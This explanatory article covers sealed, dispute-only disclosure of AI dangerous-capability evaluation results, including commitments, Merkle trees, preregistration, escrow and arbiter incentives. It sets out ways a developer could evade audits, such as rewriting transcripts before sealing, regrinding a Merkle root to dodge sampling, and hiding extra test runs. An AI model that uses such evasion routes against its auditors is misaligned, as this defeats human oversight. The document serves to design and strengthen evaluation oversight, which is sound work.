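# Sealed evaluation results in AI: committing to them now and disclosing them only in a dispute

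## What it means to seal an evaluation result and open it only in a dispute

Companies that train large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. They often publish the scores but keep most of the underlying material private, including the model, the questions and the model's answers, so readers have to take the company's word for the results. Sealed disclosure is a possible compromise. The company commits to the private material now by publishing a short code that it can't later match to different material, and it reveals the material only if an auditor or regulator disputes the result.

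The developer is the company that trains the model and makes the claim about it. The evaluator runs the tests and may work inside or outside the developer. An auditor is an independent party that checks the developer's claims and the tests behind them.

### Why both sides keep secrets

A developer's most valuable secret is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list the reasons for guarding the weights, including that training costs tens of millions of dollars and that thieves could misuse the model. Developers also hide how they built and trained the model, because knowing this would help competitors, and how its safeguards work, because knowing this would help people get around them.

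Transcripts, the full records of a test's questions and answers, are also sensitive because they can contain dangerous information. Bricman (2023) points out in *Hashmarks* that a public test on bioterrorism with the correct answers attached would amount to a handbook on the subject. The same is true of a transcript in which the model answered well.

Some of this secrecy is commercial. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they fear for their trade secrets. Another person told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Someone reading the redacted report can't tell whether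 a given redaction hides intellectual property or information needed to judge risk.

Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has already seen the questions to a student who peeked at the exam. The methods and metrics sometimes need protection too. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected the official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it controls the system and usually knows when a test is taking place.

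This secrecy makes it harder for each side to trust the other. Outside evaluators commonly reach a model through an interface on the developer's machines. They can't see which version is answering, and the developer has a motive to swap versions if its best-selling one doesn't score highest. Beers and Toner (2025) add, in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, that a developer could delete the model's logs. Evaluators also can't confirm that the developer isn't recording their questions. Because of this worry, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tried OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set. The developer can't tell whether questions it has never seen are fair, or whether the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits.

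Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let P be what the developer wants to keep private and R what the evaluator needs to know. Let Q be what the evaluator wants to keep private and S what the developer needs to know. There is a privacy problem if P and R overlap or if Q and S do, and it is mutual if both pairs overlap. The second overlap is less obvious because a developer seldom needs the questions themselves. It needs assurance that the evaluator is behaving properly, and the easy way to get that is to watch the evaluation, which exposes the questions.

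Until recently one party simply had to take the risk, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes: either the developer sent out its model or the evaluator sent in its test. (OpenMined is a nonprofit that builds privacy software; the title refers to a 2026 pilot that hid both.)

Not everyone agrees that evaluators should keep secrets. Outsiders have a fair interest in checking whether a test was any good. Sealing partly meets this objection, since the questions can stay secret during the test and be released for inspection afterwards. Secrecy may also limit how much developers can help. Anthropic staff wrote in 2023, after the evaluator now called METR had audited one of their models, that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that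 evaluators could get much of that benefit from deeper access to the model, without giving up their independence.

### Hashes, commitments and openings

The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* describes it as a way to convert any digital object into a single big number. The same file always gives the same number, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. So a developer can publish the hash of its transcripts now and hand over the transcripts in two years, and whoever receives them can recompute the hash to check that they match.

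A bare hash can reveal what it is meant to hide, though. Bricman proposed publishing dangerous questions with hashed answers, so that a developer could check its model's answers without learning the right ones. Bricman notes that this fails for a yes-or-no question, because anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. A test score has the same weakness, because a result out of 2,000 has only 2,001 possible values and a computer can hash them all in moments. Even with the deliberately slow hash that Bricman suggests, which takes about a minute per guess on one processor core, trying every possible score would take only about a day and a half.

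A commitment closes this gap. In a simple version, the developer hashes the file together with a long random number and publishes the hash. To open the commitment, the developer reveals the file and the number so that others can recompute the hash. Cryptographers call a commitment *binding* if the committer cannot change the secret afterwards, and *hiding* if nobody else can learn the secret before the commitment is opened.

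An auditor can also make the sealed commitment, as in *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026). Before a system starts work, the auditor randomly picks which of its future cases to examine, seals the list, and later reveals it with the audit record. The system can't behave better on the audited cases, because it can't identify them until the list is revealed.

A commitment cannot force anyone to open it. A developer might lose the file, refuse to produce it, or turn out to have sealed meaningless data. Outsiders would then know that something was wrong, but not what. The usual remedy is escrow, in which an outside party holds money, keys or files and releases them when agreed conditions are met. An arbiter must also decide the dispute itself. The arbiter may be a person, a panel or, for some questions, a program.

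### Earlier proposals for AI

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that developers save training records and periodic snapshots of the weights, and give an inspector only the hashes. The inspector can later check a training run against agreed rules without seeing the weights or the data. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a neutral intermediary who can see the whole evaluation. In a fuller version of that idea, an escrow organisation receives both the model and the test, runs the test on the model, reports the score and deletes everything. Under another proposal, the developer would publish a hash of every model it deploys, record the safety tests in protected hardware, and place a copy of the model in escrow. The copy would be released on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models exceed it on every tracked risk.

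The escrow organisation would solve the mutual privacy problem, but it would know both sides' secrets, so somebody else would have to watch it. Scheduled release avoids arguments about whether a complaint justifies opening the result, but the evidence may come too late to matter, since by then the model is no longer the one people worry about.

The closest match to opening a result only in a dispute comes from a related problem, disputes over who owns a copied model. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends that each claimant commit in advance to its secret key, detection method and passing threshold, and reveal them to an independent auditor if there is a dispute. The auditor allows no retuning. If a valid commitment is missing or more than one claimant passes, the outcome is "inconclusive". The paper offers this as a way to handle evidence,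 not as a rule for deciding who is legally right.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests its model on 2,000 dangerous biology questions and announces that it gave useful help on 38 of them, or 1.9%. The developer's own limit is 3%, which would be 60 answers. It publishes the score and the limit, and seals the rest. Some months later a second evaluator tests the model and reports 6%. (The companies and all the numbers are invented.)

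With 2,000 questions, chance alone would move a rate of 1.9% by only about 0.6 percentage points either way. So unless the second test was very small, something else differs between the two. What an arbiter can find out about it depends on what the developer sealed. The candidates are:

- the score, which in this example is public but which a developer could also seal;
- the transcripts, here 2,000 questions with the model's answers;
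- the test set, including any questions the developer dropped before scoring;
- the grading rules, meaning the instructions that told graders what to count as useful help;
- the test setup: the prompts, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts, and whether its safeguards were switched on;
- the weights, which identify the exact version of the model.

A developer that sealed only the score could later prove that the number was 38 all along, and nothing more.

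Two kinds of dispute can now follow. In one, the second evaluator suspects that someone removed the worst answers from the transcripts before handing them over. Comparing hashes shows whether these are the files the developer sealed. If the evaluator suspects instead that the developer altered them before sealing, an auditor can take the sealed weights and setup, put the questions to the model again and compare the answers, though small differences between runs of the same model make the comparison harder. This is a computational dispute, meaning that rerunning an agreed program can settle it.

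In the other, both sides accept the transcripts but disagree about what counts as useful help. For example, the model may have named the right technique but left out the quantities, and the developer's graders marked such answers as harmless while the second evaluator would not. This is a judgement dispute, because people have to decide it. If the arbiter reclassified just 22 of the 1,962 answers that the developer marked as harmless, about 1.1% of them, the score would reach the 3% limit. Hashes don't help here. Bricman's scheme works only for questions with one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, because answers that differ by a single letter have unrelated hashes, even if they mean the same thing.

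Real claims are often harder to check than this invented one, which includes a number and a limit. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety, particularly for biological threats. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk "that can be cleanly verified or falsified". Cotra is writing about loss of control over AI, for which there are no settled methods of measurement. If a developer never explained why its score indicates safety, opening the sealed result will not provide that explanation.

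### Who may ask, and who gets to look

An auditor, a regulator, a court or, in principle, the public might call for a sealed result to be opened, but whoever calls for it need not be the one who sees it. Sixteen companies have already accepted a division of this kind in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Belfield (2025) quotes in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* The companies may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, but they should still share more detail with "trusted actors", including their home governments. Similarly, an Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries from 2028 (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*,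 2026).

In the invented example, the results could hardly be opened in public, because the 38 successful answers should not be published. The public would see the score, the commitment and the arbiter's ruling, and would have to trust whoever examined the sealed results, so it matters a lot who picks that person. Experts have told Reuters that they worry about the independence of evaluators because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own. A right to demand openings could also do harm if it were too broad, since a competitor might raise a dispute just to see the material.

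### What assurance requires

For a sealed result to be worth much to someone who can't see it, four things have to hold.

1. The result was fixed in time. The commitment needs a date that others can trust, earlier than the second evaluator's report. There must also be only one for each test, or the developer could seal several versions and open whichever suits it.
2. It came from the named model and the named test. A commitment fixes a file whether or not its contents are true, and a developer that invents its transcripts before sealing them ends up with a perfectly valid seal on a fabrication.
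3. Someone can open it when needed. The files and the random number must still exist, and somebody must have the power to obtain them from a developer that would prefer not to hand them over.
4. The opened material can settle the dispute. For the question of whether the transcripts are real, this means having the weights and the setup as well as the answers. For the question of what counts as useful help, it means grading rules precise enough to apply to the contested answers, and an arbiter whose reading of them both sides will accept.

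## What the mathematics of commitments guarantees

Cryptography covers only part of the first of those four conditions. Binding and hiding have exact definitions, and both depend on assumptions that cryptographers believe but haven't proved.

### Hiding and binding

A commitment has the form c = Com(m; r), where m is the secret message, r is a random number that the developer draws anew for each commitment, and c is the short value that it publishes. The developer opens the commitment by revealing m and r.

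Cryptographers define hiding through a game. An opponent picks two messages of equal length, say the scores "38" and "60". The developer chooses one by coin toss, commits to it with a fresh random value r, and shows the opponent the commitment c. The scheme is hiding if no opponent with realistic computing power can identify the chosen message noticeably more than half the time. This requirement is strong because c must be useless even to someone who has already narrowed the secret down to two candidates.

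The developer is the opponent in the definition of binding. The scheme is binding if nobody with realistic computing power can produce two different messages, m and m′, and two random numbers, r and r′, such that Com(m; r) = Com(m′; r′). The developer may prepare both messages before it publishes anything, so a scheme that only prevents changes after publication is not enough.

No commitment scheme can be both hiding and binding against someone with unlimited computing power. If the commitment c reveals nothing at all about the message m, then every possible message has some random value r that produces the same c. A developer with unlimited computing power could find the r for any message it liked and open the commitment to that message.

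In this notation the simple hash commitment is c = H(r ‖ m), where H is a hash such as SHA-256, which gives 256 bits (32 bytes), and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. If the length of r is fixed beforehand, two different openings of c would give a *collision*, two different inputs with the same hash, so the commitment is binding if nobody can find one. If the length isn't fixed, the developer can split the same joined string in different places. Suppose the developer counted 138 useful answers and the string ends in 7138. The developer can open it as a random number ending in 7 followed by the score 138, or as one ending in 71 followed by the score 38.

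The obvious way to find a collision is to hash many different files until two of them match. After k hashes there are about k²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2ⁿ if the hash is n bits long, so a match becomes likely when k is around 2^(n/2). This "birthday attack" works on every hash function. As the Japanese telecommunications company NTT explains, cryptographers therefore count a hash function as broken once somebody finds a faster way. For SHA-256 the birthday attack takes about 2¹²⁸ hashes, which would take roughly eleven billion years on a network that computed a billion trillion hashes a second.

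Hiding needs a different assumption from binding. A hash could have no findable collisions, and so be binding, yet still copy the first few letters of the file into its output. So cryptographers usually assume that the hash behaves like a random function, with no relation between input and output that anyone can exploit. 3Blue1Brown's *Computer Science*, a set of lessons from a mathematics education site, explains that in practice there is believed to be no better way to find an input that produces a given output than repeated guessing and checking.

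### When guessing is enough

Someone who has the bare hash of a test score can find the score by guessing, since a percentage with one decimal place has only 1,001 possible values and a count out of 2,000 has only 2,001. If the score is hashed together with a secret 256-bit value r, the guesser must also find r, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

Long secrets can be guessed in the same way if they are predictable. In November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, one of many cryptographers who had advance notice of an Anthropic result, tweeted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. The title was 16 words of specialist mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recounts how Michael DeBono recovered it with two AI models, Gemini and Fable, "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be". DeBono could confirm the guess, so the hash can't have included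 a long secret random number. A developer that sealed its transcripts without such a number would be similarly exposed, since many of a model's answers are stock refusals, and anyone with access to the model can generate plausible versions of the rest.

Cryptographers call a random value mixed into a hash a *salt*. In password storage, the salt can be public. It stops an attacker from computing one table of hashes in advance and using it against everybody, but it doesn't stop the attacker from guessing one person's password. In a commitment, however, the salt has to stay secret until the commitment is opened.

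Hashmarks, Bricman's hashed benchmark answers, use a public salt, namely the question itself. The procedure is meant to keep the correct answers even from the auditor who assembles the test:

1. Several experts write questions and answers, hash each answer together with its question, and send the auditor the questions and the hashes.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they can, hash their answers in the same way, and leave the rest blank.
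3. The auditor throws out any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with the hashed answers, and developers can check their own models against them.

A secret salt would defeat the purpose of a hashmark, because a developer couldn't check an answer without the salt. But anyone who can check one answer can check many, so a hashmark can't be hiding in the strict sense and can only make guessing slow. With the slow hash that Bricman suggests, checking a list of 100 candidate answers takes an hour and forty minutes.

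Better language models make this worse. A model that seldom gets the right answer on the first try may still produce it within a hundred tries, and an attacker can hash the most likely candidates first. Bricman accepts this weakness and argues that such a model already has some of the knowledge, so the attacker gains less than it seems. That is partly fair, but the attacker still learns from the hashmark which of the hundred answers is right, and that could matter a lot if the answer is a dangerous procedure.

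Bricman also considers revealing only the number of correct answers, but rejects this as a solution. An attacker could change one answer at a time and learn that the old answer was right whenever the total fell.

### Opening one transcript out of 2,000

A Merkle tree lets the developer in the invented example open its 2,000 sealed transcripts one at a time. If the developer sealed them as a single file, it would have to open all of them or none.

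The developer adds 48 blank entries to bring the total to 2,048, or 2¹¹, and hashes each entry together with its own random number. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 1,024 hashes. It repeats this pairing until, after 11 rounds in total, one hash remains, called the *root*. The developer publishes only this 32-byte root.

To open transcript 731, the developer hands over the transcript, its random number and 11 other hashes, one from each level below the root. The auditor hashes the transcript with its random number, joins the result to the neighbouring hash, hashes the pair, and repeats this at each level up to the root. If the last result equals the published root, transcript 731 was in that place in the tree when the developer published the root. The 11 hashes take up 352 bytes, at 32 bytes each. The proof grows slowly with the number of transcripts, so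 two million transcripts would need 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

Each transcript needs its own random number because opening number 731 also reveals the hash of its neighbour. Without the random number, an auditor who guessed that the neighbour was a known question followed by a stock refusal could confirm the guess by hashing it. Each entry should also contain its question's number, or the developer could fill several places with copies of the same harmless transcript.

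### How many transcripts an auditor needs to open

Suppose someone at the developer altered a fraction f of the transcripts before sealing them. A transcript drawn at random is unaltered with probability 1 − f. If the auditor draws n of them independently, all n are unaltered with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. So the chance of drawing at least one altered transcript is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 5% (100 of the 2,000 transcripts) and n = 60, this comes to 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. It is slightly higher if the auditor never draws the same transcript twice. A sample of 60 would expose, on average, only about one of the 38 answers that gave useful help, which is an advantage when the answers are dangerous.

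The invented developer could cheat by altering far fewer than 5% of its transcripts. If its model had really given useful help 60 times, which is exactly the 3% limit, the developer could bring the count down to 38 by rewriting 22 transcripts, or 1.1% of the total. Opening 60 transcripts at random would turn up at least one of the 22 only about 49% of the time, and the auditor would have to open about 270 to get back to 95%. Random openings are good at catching wholesale fabrication but much weaker against a few well-chosen edits, which are enough to cheat with when a score is close to its limit.

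The formula also assumes that the developer couldn't predict the sample. The developer can cheat if the sample is computed from the root, which might be done so that nobody has to be trusted to choose it. The developer changes a random number somewhere in the tree, gets a new root and therefore a new sample, and repeats this until the sample misses every altered transcript. Against a 95% chance of detection, this takes about 22 attempts on average, which can be done in seconds. The auditor should choose the sample after the developer has published the root, or both sides can use a public random number drawn after that time, such as a lottery result.

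An auditor who draws an altered transcript may not notice the alteration. The auditor can detect an edit made after sealing because the transcript no longer matches the root. But a transcript edited before sealing does match, so the auditor has to recognise the edit some other way, for instance by putting the question to the model again. If the auditor recognises only half of the altered transcripts, the effective f is 2.5% instead of 5%, and the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%.

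### What a valid seal leaves open

No commitment scheme can prevent a developer from sealing made-up transcripts, but a public timestamp makes it a little harder to keep them consistent with how the model really behaves. Under RFC 3161, a widely used internet standard, the developer sends a hash of the file to a timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time and never sees the file. The developer then has to finish any forgery before it knows which answers an auditor will sample or what a second evaluator will find. It could still produce a consistent forgery, since it has the model and can study it.

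A developer can also seal several honest results and open only the best. Suppose the model's true rate were 3%, and each run used fresh questions of the same kind. The count would average 60 answers, with a standard deviation of about 7.6. If the developer ran the test 20 times, the lowest count would typically be about 46, or 2.3%, and the commitment to that run would still open correctly. Results would vary less if the developer repeated the same questions, but a developer can also vary the prompts and tools. A dispute over private testing on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, concerned this kind of selection.

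The usual remedy comes from medicine, where researchers register a trial's protocol before they run it. Before starting the invented test, the developer would publish a commitment to the questions, the grading rules, the 3% limit, the model's hash, the settings and the number of runs. If it committed to one run and made 20, an auditor who found the other 19 would have clear evidence that it broke the protocol. Without the commitment, the auditor might only be able to argue that the extra runs were bad practice.

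One current attempt to build this for AI is a format called PRML, which its developer describes in a funding pitch on Manifund, a site where donors back projects. Before a run, the evaluator writes nine fields, including the metric, the dataset and the pass threshold, into a file. Software hashes the file with SHA-256, obtains a timestamp and can also enter the hash in a public log. Afterwards, anyone can check the record offline and get a result of pass, fail or tampered. The developer acknowledges that this shows only that the evaluator set the threshold before the run, not that the result is correct. The format can't yet tie the registered file to evidence from the run itself, and adding that link is the largest item in the project's $30,000 budget.

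Evaluators do seem to rarely publish their pass thresholds in a usable form. The same developer read all 29 case studies from the 2025 and 2026 rounds of Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which asks participants to publish these thresholds. A reader could work out the decision rule in three of the case studies, and only one stated a number.

Other proposals also call for registration. According to the pitch, a January 2026 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, compares writing down criteria in advance to scientific preregistration, and a 48-author paper on frontier auditing recommends registering evaluation protocols before the results are known. A protocol called PREP-Eval calls for a timestamped registration. Evaluation Cards, a reporting format, also mentions hashes of registrations that stay private, which is close to what sealed disclosure needs. But when its makers checked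 635 benchmarks, none had the preregistration field filled in.

The pitch comes from a developer who wants to sell the remedy and had not yet closed a paid pilot. It also includes a good objection from an assurance firm, which said that its own assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. A hash adds little when the client trusts the firm, but it adds more when the people relying on the result have no relationship with the firm, as is usually the case for the public.

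However, a developer can game registration by running the test privately, seeing a score of 1.9%, registering a limit of 3%, and then running the test again officially. The registration would be genuine and its timestamp correct, so an auditor would need to know about the private run to catch this.

That requires a log of every run. Each entry has a number and contains the hash of the entry before it, and the developer regularly publishes the latest hash. Anyone who later removed run 4 would change every hash after it. If the developer then opens run 7, the auditor can ask for runs 1 to 6. Developers may object that publishing a hash for each run tells competitors how much testing they do and when. They could instead publish one at fixed intervals, even every 50 milliseconds, whether or not there had been a new run. The log can show that nobody has deleted an entry, but not that every run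 was entered, because a developer could hide a run by doing it on machines the log doesn't cover. To check for missing runs, an auditor would need to compare the log with an outside record, such as how much computing time the company used.

Finally, the developer may refuse to open the commitment, or may no longer be able to. If it loses r, it could produce every genuine transcript and still have no way to prove that they were the sealed ones. Copies held by others help against both loss and refusal. The developer could generate all 2,048 random numbers from one 32-byte seed, leave the seed with one custodian, and leave an encrypted copy of the transcripts and its key with another. Every additional copy can leak, however, so a developer has the most reason not to copy the most dangerous transcripts. A contract can also penalise a refusal to open, but the penalty depends on courts and deposits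 rather than on cryptography.

### Commitments that have to last for years

A dispute may come long after the sealing, but binding can survive the later discovery of a way to find SHA-256 collisions. To cheat using a collision, the developer must construct both versions *before* it publishes c, so a method discovered in 2032 doesn't help a developer that published in 2026. That developer would have to find a second file that matches a hash it can no longer change. For a sound 256-bit hash, this takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, compared with about 2¹²⁸ to find a collision.

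Hiding is more vulnerable, because anyone can save c today and attack it later. A longer random number helps. If r has 512 bits and the hash spreads its outputs evenly, each possible score has around 2²⁵⁶ values of r that produce the same c, so even unlimited computing power couldn't identify the right score.

AI has made forecasts about cryptography harder. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, argues that hash-based methods should resist AI better than lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points used in much of the newer encryption, because hashes are "less patterned". Ben-Sasson is a cryptographer who has studied hash functions for years, but he isn't a neutral judge, because he runs StarkWare, a company in the field of proof systems that he helped to invent. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, discusses an improved attack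 that an Anthropic model found on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. NTT notes that hash designers often borrow techniques from ciphers of this family. Attacking a weakened cipher is far easier than finding a collision in SHA-256, but the result suggests that lattices aren't the only target.

The timestamp may be the weakest part, since it depends on the authority's digital signature as well as on a hash. Anyone who can forge old signatures can backdate a commitment. In November 2026 Anthropic published an AI-found quantum attack on two lattice-based standards, one of which, ML-DSA, is used for signatures. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports a review panel's estimate that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security level, so it has no practical use at present. The panel still advised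 organisations to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations.

A developer could follow that advice by sealing the same files with two unrelated hashes, each with its own random number. It could then cheat only by breaking both. This weakens secrecy, because a leak in either hash would expose the files. To protect the date, the developer could ask a second authority to timestamp the original timestamp before its signature scheme weakens, or print the 64-character root in a newspaper.

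## Contracts signed in private and revealed only in a dispute

Cryptography can't force a developer to open its commitment, so something else has to deter refusal. People who build cryptocurrency systems have worked on much the same problem, in which two parties who don't trust each other want to keep an agreement private but enforceable if one of them cheats.

### A bet that stays private until somebody cheats

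A blockchain is a public record that many computers keep and check together. On some blockchains, including Ethereum, people can store programs, called smart contracts, that hold money and pay it out according to their code. Every computer on the network runs the program on the same inputs and has to get the same result, so nobody needs to trust the person who started the program. The drawbacks are that anyone can read the program and that users pay a fee, measured in units called gas, for each step it runs.

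Li, Palanisamy and Xu (2019), in *Scalable and Privacy-preserving Design of On/Off-chain Smart Contracts*, keep most of the program off the blockchain unless there is a dispute. Their method has four stages:

1. The parties split the contract in two. The public part only takes deposits and pays money out. The private part contains the sensitive rules and any long computation. The parties also add a few functions to each part for use in a dispute.
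2. One party puts the public part on the blockchain. All of them sign the private part, and each keeps a copy with everyone's signature.
3. When the time comes, the parties run the private part on their own computers and one of them submits the result. The others then have a fixed period in which to challenge it.
4. If the result is false, any honest party can send the signed copy to the public contract, which checks the signatures and starts the private part as a new program on the blockchain. The whole network runs that program, and the public contract pays out according to its result.

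Li and colleagues tried this with a bet between two people, Alice and Bob. Each pays 1 ether (Ethereum's currency) into the public contract, and either can take it back if the other hasn't paid by the deadline. After the event, the loser has until a second deadline to release the 2 ether to the winner. If they do, the betting rules stay private for good. If not, the winner submits the signed copy, and the network determines who won and pays them.

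On an Ethereum test network, checking the signatures and starting the private part of the contract took 225,082 units of gas, and returning the result took another 37,745. At $3,000 per ether and 30 billionths of an ether per unit of gas, that comes to about $24, plus the gas for the betting rules.

The bet is enforceable because the private part is a short program that gives the same answer on every computer, so the network can settle a dispute by running it. Enforcement is also easier because the money is already in the contract, so nobody has to collect it from the loser. But the program can't find out on its own what happened in the outside world. *How To Save Fees in Bitcoin Smart Contracts* (Maddaloni, Marchesin and Zunino, 2024) uses the example of a bet on three sports matches. An outsider, whom both bettors have to trust, commits beforehand to secret messages that stand for the possible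 results and reveals the right one after each match.

In the basic version of Alice and Bob's bet, a loser who refuses to pay risks nothing beyond the bet, while the winner has to pay the fee and publish the rules. Li and colleagues therefore recommend compulsory security deposits when the private part is expensive to run, so the cheat covers the honest party's costs. The honest party must also keep watch, because a false result stands if nobody challenges it in time. Maddaloni and colleagues list the need for constant monitoring as a limitation of their Bitcoin design, which also falls back on the blockchain when somebody cheats.

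### A sealed result as a contract

The hypothetical developer could sign a contract of this kind with an auditor when it seals its 2,000 transcripts. A short program can check that a transcript belongs to the published root, count the answers that the graders marked as useful help, and compare the count with 60. The developer would leave a deposit, which the auditor would receive if the files failed any check.

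The challenge period would have to be long. In the example, the second evaluator reported its 6% some months after the developer's announcement, and a period of a week or two would have ended by then. The deposit has to stay locked for the whole period.

A bigger problem is that if the developer had to send a dangerous transcript to the blockchain to show that it matches the root, the transcript would become public. A dispute between Alice and Bob reveals only their betting rules. The developer could send the transcript to the auditor privately instead, but if the auditor then denied receiving it, no program could determine which of them was lying. The network couldn't put the questions to the model again either, because every computer on it would need the weights, though researchers have designed protocols that narrow such a dispute to one small step of the model's computation. The parties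 therefore need a person who can look at private material and tell the contract what to do.

### Mediators who act only when called

*Escrow protocols for cryptocurrencies*, by Goldfeder, Bonneau and colleagues, studies payments for physical goods, where no program can check whether a parcel arrived. In the simplest arrangement, which the illegal marketplace Silk Road used, the buyer pays a mediator, who passes the money to the seller. The mediator has to act in every sale and can steal the money. The paper cites a study of 40 Bitcoin exchanges, about 40% of which had failed, often leaving their customers with nothing.

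A safer arrangement locks the money so that any two of three keys can release it. The buyer, seller and mediator each hold one key. If the sale goes well, the buyer and seller sign together. If they disagree, the mediator hears both sides and signs with whichever is in the right. Cryptographers call this protocol *optimistic* because it needs the mediator only when something goes wrong. The mediator can't take the money alone but could still collude with the buyer or seller. No escrow can prevent this, since a mediator must be able to pay one side over the other's objection.

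The same paper describes a protocol called encrypt-and-swap, which also stops the loser from blocking the outcome. The buyer and seller each hold half of the key to the money. Each encrypts their half so that only the mediator can read it, then gives the other the encrypted half and a zero-knowledge proof that it is the real one. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In a dispute, the winner takes the loser's encrypted half to the mediator, who decrypts it.

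A similar arrangement could work for an encrypted copy of the sealed transcripts. The auditor could hold the copy and its decryption key, with the key in a form that only the arbiter can unlock, so the developer couldn't block disclosure. A proof could show that the key was the right one, but not that the encrypted file contained the sealed transcripts. To check that, the arbiter would have to decrypt the file and compare hashes, and could treat a file of junk as a refusal to disclose.

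Mediators can also refuse to act, or demand a bribe before acting. Goldfeder and colleagues offer two remedies. The mediator can put up a bond as large as the payment and get it back only when the case is settled. Or the buyer and seller can each pick the same number of mediators and agree on one more, and the majority decides.

They also point out that a merchant may want to hide how often customers dispute its sales, while customers would like to know. Some of their protocols leave disputes visible on the blockchain, and others hide them. With sealed results, the public is in the customer's position. It can't see the material, so its only evidence may be how often others have challenged a developer and how those challenges ended.

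### Settling without revealing the terms

*zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025) keeps the terms of a contract private even while the blockchain pays out on it. The parties write the contract as code, sign it, and publish only a commitment to it and the sum at stake. Later, an independent evaluator collects the facts and feeds them into a secure enclave, a processor area designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its memory. The enclave runs the contract to calculate each side's share of the money. A zero-knowledge proof links the result to one of the registered contracts without revealing which, and the blockchain pays each side.

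Registering a contract takes about 1.2 million units of gas and settling it about 0.35 million, which together cost roughly $140 at the prices used above. A laptop produced the settlement proof in 2.18 seconds. The proof establishes only that somebody holds a signed contract matching a registered commitment. The correctness of the shares depends on the enclave, so a flaw in the hardware could lead to a valid proof of a wrong payment.

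Liu and Green give the example of a rental deposit of 2 ether. At the end of the lease, the landlord submits the hash of an inspection report, which the tenant can accept or dispute. If the tenant disputes it, the deposit stays locked until a human arbitrator signs a decision on how to split it. The cryptography keeps the lease private and makes the payment reliable, but a person still has to decide whether the tenant damaged the property. The hypothetical developer could likewise keep its transcripts and grading rules from the public, but an arbitrator would still have to read the contested answers.

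### How good the arbiter has to be

Arbiters make mistakes, and a party in the wrong may hope to benefit from one. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) works out how many mistakes an escrow can tolerate.

A buyer puts the price x into a contract, and the seller is supposed to deliver the goods. If the buyer accepts delivery, the seller gets x. To dispute it, the buyer has to add a wager λ. If the seller then gives up, the buyer gets everything back. If the seller matches the wager, both send evidence to an arbiter, who picks the wrong side with probability γ. The winner gets x + λ, the loser gets nothing, and the other λ pays the arbiter.

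Take an honest seller whom the buyer falsely accuses. Giving up brings in nothing. Fighting brings in x if the arbiter is right, which has probability 1 − γ, and costs λ if the arbiter errs. So the honest seller fights if

x(1 − γ) − λγ > 0, which means λ < x(1 − γ)/γ.

A seller who never delivered can win only through a mistake. For this seller to give up, fighting has to lose money on average:

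xγ − λ(1 − γ) < 0, which means λ > xγ/(1 − γ).

A buyer who received the goods and disputes anyway faces the same gamble, because the honest seller will fight. The buyer recovers the price if the arbiter errs and loses the wager otherwise, so the same lower limit makes a false dispute unprofitable. (Schwartzbach's own condition for the buyer is a little weaker, which doesn't affect the result.) Putting the two limits together gives

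xγ/(1 − γ) < λ < x(1 − γ)/γ.

Within this range honesty is the equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by cheating while the other stays honest. If the wager is too small, cheats will gamble on the arbiter making a mistake, and if it is too large, honest people won't risk defending themselves. The lower limit is below the upper one only if γ is less than 1/2, so the arbiter has to be right more than half the time.

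When λ equals x, being honest beats cheating by at least x(1 − 2γ), and this margin shrinks quickly as the arbiter gets worse:

| Arbiter's error rate γ | Smallest wager | Largest wager | Margin when λ = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11x | 9x | 0.8x |
| 0.3 | 0.43x | 2.33x | 0.4x |
| 0.45 | 0.82x | 1.22x | 0.1x |
| 0.5 | none | none | 0 |

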